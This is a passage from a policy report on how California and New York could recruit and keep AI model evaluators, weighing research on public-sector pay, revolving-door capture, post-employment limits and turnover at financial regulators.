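CAISI's guidance on methods is more dependable, since anyone can use it. NIST has published a document on the statistics of model evaluations, which would help an official ask better questions about a result like Larkspur's. It is also seeking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft advice for measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. California and New York could comment on what regulators need developers to disclose, though they would need someone who understands the draft.

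The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets federal agencies lend staff to states, so CAISI could lend an evaluator to a state for two years. That seems unlikely under the current administration, and CAISI has few people to spare. A state could instead lend a promising engineer to CAISI, where they would learn to test frontier models from people who do it regularly. The state would have to manage without them for a year or two, and they might not come back.

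## Studies of whether higher pay gives governments better staff

California could raise the midpoint salary of its technical adviser by a third, from $133,500 to $178,000 a year. When economists tested a raise of that size for government jobs in Mexico, it attracted abler applicants and led more of them to accept. Studies of regulators who can leave for better pay in industry have more mixed results. None of this research covers people who test AI models, so applying it to Cal OES or DIGIT takes some care.

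### A randomized raise in Mexico

In 2011, Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents to find problems with public services in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas and work with local authorities to fix them. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) used the recruitment drive as an experiment. According to J-PAL's summary, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month (about $500), and the other 41 advertised 3,750 pesos. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

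Applicants at the better-paid sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on motivation for public service, so the extra money didn't deter people who cared about the work. If IQ scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random applicant from a better-paid site would outscore one from a worse-paid site only about 55% of the time.

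The effect on acceptance was larger. The program randomly chose which eligible applicants to offer jobs, and about 43% accepted at the lower wage, compared with 58% at the higher one. If an office with one vacancy made offers to three suitable candidates in turn, at the Mexican acceptance rates all three would refuse 19% of the time at the lower wage and 7% of the time at the higher one.

Dal Bó and colleagues estimate a labor supply elasticity of around 2, so a 1% raise increases the number of people willing to take the job by about 2%. At that rate, a state would have to raise pay by 41% to double the number of willing candidates. That would bring the technical adviser's salary to about $189,000, almost exactly the bottom of CCST's range for its adviser at Cal OES.

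The average applicant in the Mexican study had earned 4,276 pesos a month in their last job, so the lower wage was a 12% pay cut and the higher wage was a 17% raise. California could do much the same for an ordinary AI engineer with two to five years' experience, whose median salary is $147,000. The adviser's current midpoint is 9% below that, and $178,000 would be 21% above it. But someone on Anthropic's average visa salary of $264,000 would still take a 33% pay cut, compared with 49% at the current midpoint, and would lose their shares as well.

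The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a modest raise would help a state recruit good engineers from ordinary companies. It is much weaker evidence that one would help recruit people like Dana, the invented evaluator from a frontier lab. It also didn't measure whether the better-paid agents did better work.

Higher pay helped most with unattractive locations. At the lower wage, every extra ten kilometers from home reduced the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, while distance made almost no difference at the higher wage. A raise might also help fill jobs in Sacramento or Albany, although leaving San Francisco or New York City is a much bigger change than a longer commute.

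### Career prospects and public spirit in Zambia

Some officials worry that better rewards attract people who care less about the public. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), using recruitment for a new rural health worker job that Zambia's government created in 2010. They randomly split 48 districts into two groups. Recruitment posters emphasized the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer in one group and serving the community in the other.

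Pay was the same everywhere, so the experiment tested the effect of career prospects, not salaries. Once hired, all the recruits got the same information about promotion and trained together for a year. Any later difference in their work should therefore come from who had applied, not from what they hoped to gain once hired.

The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. Those applicants seemed slightly less committed to their communities on average, though that difference could easily be due to chance. There was no such difference among the top-ranked applicants, and the selection panels put a lot of weight on skills.

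The health workers hired through the career posters made 29% more household visits and organized twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, about 16% of young children were underweight, compared with 21% elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for that difference just includes zero, but the statistical evidence for an average improvement across all the health measures is much stronger.

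Ashraf and colleagues have an explanation that fits AI well, which is that talented people usually have better-paid alternatives, so those who apply for a government job anyway must care about the work. Suppose an engineer applies if the state salary, plus the dollar value they place on public service, is at least as much as their other offer. If the state salary is $133,500, an engineer with an offer of $147,000 will apply if they value public service at $13,500 a year or more, while one with a lab offer of $264,000 would have to value it at $130,500 or more.

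If the state raises the salary to $178,000, the engineer with the $147,000 offer will apply even with no interest in public service. The engineer with the lab offer will apply only if they value public service at $86,000 a year or more. The raise would bring in more people who mainly want the money, but few of them would be people a lab wants to hire. If the office chose randomly from this larger pool, it could end up with less committed staff. Picking the most able applicants would probably avoid this.

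Picking the most able applicants requires a panel that can recognize them. Ashraf and colleagues list this among their conditions for expecting similar results elsewhere. It is the condition California is least likely to meet, because an IT exam that doesn't cover machine learning won't identify the most able applicants. Until the state has a better test, some of the money for higher salaries will go to less able people.

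States would also find it hard to offer the career prospects advertised in the Zambian posters. A health worker there could hope to go from $290 a month to $530 as an entry-level nurse, though by 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for higher-level training. On a two-person team like the one at Cal OES, an evaluator's obvious next step is a job with one of the companies whose filings they read.

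### Working harder for a future employer, or going easy on one

The prospect of a lab job could change how evaluators treat developers. Evaluators might ask harder questions to show their skill, which economists call the "human capital" or "schooling" hypothesis. Or they might go easy on companies that could hire them, which economists call "rent seeking" or "regulatory capture."

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, found mostly the former at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms.

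SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on the study's measure of specialization was associated with 28% higher damages. These lawyers were also more likely to have charged the company's chief executive and to have referred the case for criminal prosecution. On a few measures, however, enforcement was weaker among future specialists based in Washington, who had easier access to senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

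The study covers only cases the SEC had already filed, so it can't detect a lawyer who did a future employer a favor by never bringing a case. This seriously limits how well it applies to AI, because an evaluator's most important decision will often be whether to raise a concern at all.

Research on banking also mostly supports the schooling hypothesis. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense. The rise in departures makes more sense if strict enforcement makes regulators' knowledge more valuable. If banks mainly hired regulators to reward them for leniency, departures would be unlikely to rise when enforcement was tough.

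Many US patent examiners leave for law firms that file applications on behalf of inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million US patent applications to the later careers of the examiners who decided them. It found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers where they wanted to work.

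The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. The patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. Examiners probably weren't just picking out their future employers' best applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialty. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal.

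The results may differ partly because of who can see the work. Law firms that might hire trial lawyers can watch them in court, while patent examiners work mostly alone, and their busy supervisors tend to approve decisions without much checking. Reading confidential risk summaries is more like examining patents, especially in an office where nobody else could tell if the evaluator missed something.

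However, a lab would probably hire a state evaluator for their skill at testing models, which gives the evaluator a reason to do the state job well. It might hire a senior policy official partly for their contacts in government, so being lenient toward labs would do less harm to that official's prospects. States may therefore face a greater risk of leniency from managers who hope to join a lab than from engineers who do.

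Favoritism would also be harder to detect in AI than in patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms, but an AI evaluator who might work for any of six large developers could be lenient with all six, and a comparison between developers would not reveal it. An office could instead ask someone who doesn't want a lab job, such as a professor on loan, to repeat a few of the evaluator's reviews.

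### Do limits on later jobs keep people away?

California limits lobbying by former officials for a year, and New York has a stricter two-year rule. Such limits could be a cheap substitute for higher pay if they prevent leniency, but they could also make recruitment harder.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied a federal rule that bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on a new employer's behalf for a year. The rule applies only to people whose base salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Using payroll records for 22 million federal employees, they found 33 agencies where an unusual number of people earned just under the threshold. They estimate that about half of the staff at these agencies gave up pay, an average of $6,400, to stay exempt from the rule. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found similar behavior among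 congressional staff, whose lobbying limits have a separate salary threshold.

The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013. Once it applied, SEC attorneys above the threshold increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that the prospect of industry jobs had been making them lenient. This seems to contradict the findings of deHaan and colleagues, who also studied the SEC. Both findings could be right if lawyers who want industry jobs bring fewer cases but pursue those cases aggressively.

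The effect on recruitment looks small. In a model by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending the ban to two years would reduce the supply of federal workers by 0.13% and leniency by 0.5%. A summary of another version of the study, Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, puts the loss of workers at 0.14%. But these numbers are small partly because people can avoid the ban by keeping their salaries down.

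Limits on later jobs may deter more people when there is no way around them. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) studied state laws that make legislators wait before becoming lobbyists. After a state passed one, the number of new candidates fell by about 15%, and sitting legislators became more likely to run again. This suggests that a strict limit for evaluators could discourage applications but encourage current evaluators to stay.

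Politicians are a poor comparison for engineers, however, because lobbying is an obvious next career for a legislator but few evaluators would want to do it. New York's rule is more likely to deter evaluators than a ban on lobbying alone, because it might also cover evaluation work at a lab.

Fisman and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Brancaccio and Kang of officials who help issue municipal bonds, which is closer to the work of a state agency. When states limited the jobs these officials could take later, the bonds became less complex, which may be because the underwriters who sell them had less influence. This is some evidence that such limits can improve the work of state employees, but it doesn't show how many good candidates the limits deter.

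### Financial regulators with their own pay scales

Congress has exempted several financial regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale, and the SEC is the most useful example. In 2001, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed current and former SEC staff and found that inadequate pay was the main reason people left (*Securities And Exchange Commission*, 2001). The following year, the SEC gained the power to pay about as much as other federal financial regulators. It testified in April 2002 that this did not, and should not, mean matching private salaries.

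A later update to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) reports that annual turnover at the SEC fell from 15% in 2000 to 7.5% in 2005. In an office of two, that drop would cut the chance of losing at least one person in a given year from 28% to 14%. Staff were also happier with their pay and jobs by 2004, according to Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004).

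Higher pay was not the only reason turnover fell at the SEC. In 2003, the agency also got a much bigger budget and permission to hire accountants, examiners and attorneys faster, which may have eased its staff's crushing workloads. The stock market slump after 2000 probably also left them fewer private jobs to move to. Still, pay had been the main complaint, and turnover halved even though SEC salaries stayed far below Wall Street's.

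How an agency sets raises can also affect its staffing. In *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2025) studied nine financial regulators that replaced nearly automatic raises with performance-based ones. Employees produced more new regulations, but voluntary departures rose from around 8% of staff a year to 12% or 13%, an increase of between 43% and 57%. Performance pay seems to have made good regulators more attractive to private employers, while making government pay less predictable.

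The SEC was one of those nine agencies, and it introduced performance pay in 2002, just as its turnover was starting to fall. The higher salaries and other changes probably outweighed the effect of performance pay. A state that wants to keep an evaluator should probably offer a higher fixed salary rather than a bonus that depends on an annual review. A manager who doesn't understand model evaluations would also find it hard to judge an evaluator's performance fairly.

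Chen and colleagues also found that people who had given up little pay to join the government were especially likely to leave after the reforms, while those who had taken large pay cuts were more likely to stay. This is encouraging for states that want to recruit from labs, because someone who gives up half their salary and all their future stock to read safety frameworks is unlikely to have joined for the pay.

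GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) explains that Congress also required certain financial regulators to keep their pay comparable, partly so that they wouldn't compete with one another for staff. California has no such requirement for its SB 53 jobs. The attorney general's technical adviser could leave for CCST's better-paid post at Cal OES, and California would be no better staffed overall.

Better pay doesn't solve every problem with state regulation. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) compared federal and state supervisors, who by rule take turns examining the same banks. The published abstract reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers attributed the gap to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for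 the claim that the revolving door had made state regulators lenient.

According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, state regulators disputed the findings, objecting to some of the data and to the fact that two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve, itself a federal bank supervisor. But the concern about local economies applies to California, which is home to most of the leading US labs. Even if a well-paid evaluator documented a weak safety claim thoroughly, the state's leaders could decide not to act on it.

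### A few evaluators and a much larger pay gap

The pay gaps in these studies are mostly smaller than the gap between state offices and frontier labs. The table compares salaries only. For Mexico, the alternative salary is the average applicant's previous wage. For patent examiners, the ratio uses the midpoint of each salary range.

| Job | Public salary | Alternative salary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
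| Mexican agents, lower wage | 3,750 pesos a month | 4,276 pesos a month | 1.1 |
| Mexican agents, higher wage | 5,000 pesos a month | 4,276 pesos a month | 0.9 |
| US patent examiners after about two years | $75,000–$104,000 | $100,000–$160,000 | 1.5 |
| Financial regulators who left government | $135,000 | $205,000 | 1.5 |
| California technical adviser, compared with Anthropic | $133,500 | $264,000 | 2.0 |

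The difference is much larger for total compensation. Chen and colleagues estimate that the financial regulators who left earned nearly $300,000 in their new jobs, including bonuses. If government benefits add half of salary, as assumed earlier for California, that is about 1.5 times their total compensation in government. Anthropic's average employee receives 6.4 times the technical adviser's total compensation.

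So a state can't use these studies to estimate how many lab employees it would attract by paying $250,000 instead of $150,000. The UK AI Security Institute has hired good evaluators despite a pay gap this large, but a raise might attract fewer people to a job that is mainly reading documents.

The results are also harder to apply when a state hires very few people. An average improvement across 350 Mexican agents is useful to a government hiring on that scale, but a state that hires one evaluator could pay more and still choose badly, or pay the current rate and find an excellent candidate who wants the job.

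Departures are more damaging in small teams. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 64% of people who started in banking regulation in 2008 were still in the field three years later, down from 88% of those who started in 1988. The best-educated tended to leave soonest. If a team had two evaluators, each with an independent 64% chance of staying for three years, it would have a 59% chance of losing at least one of them.

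Tougher rules could increase that risk. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, companies on average appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after an agency substantially tightened the rules for those companies. If California adopts mandatory safety standards, labs may want to hire the same evaluators the state needs to apply them.

Because California needs so few evaluators, it would lose little if higher pay attracted nobody better. Giving two evaluators a one-third raise would cost about $89,000 a year, less than 3% of the state's SB 53 budget. But if California had to give the same raise to everyone in the adviser's job classification, and there were 1,000 of them, it would cost about $45 million a year. A special allowance for model evaluators, like the UK's for its technical staff, would avoid that expense.
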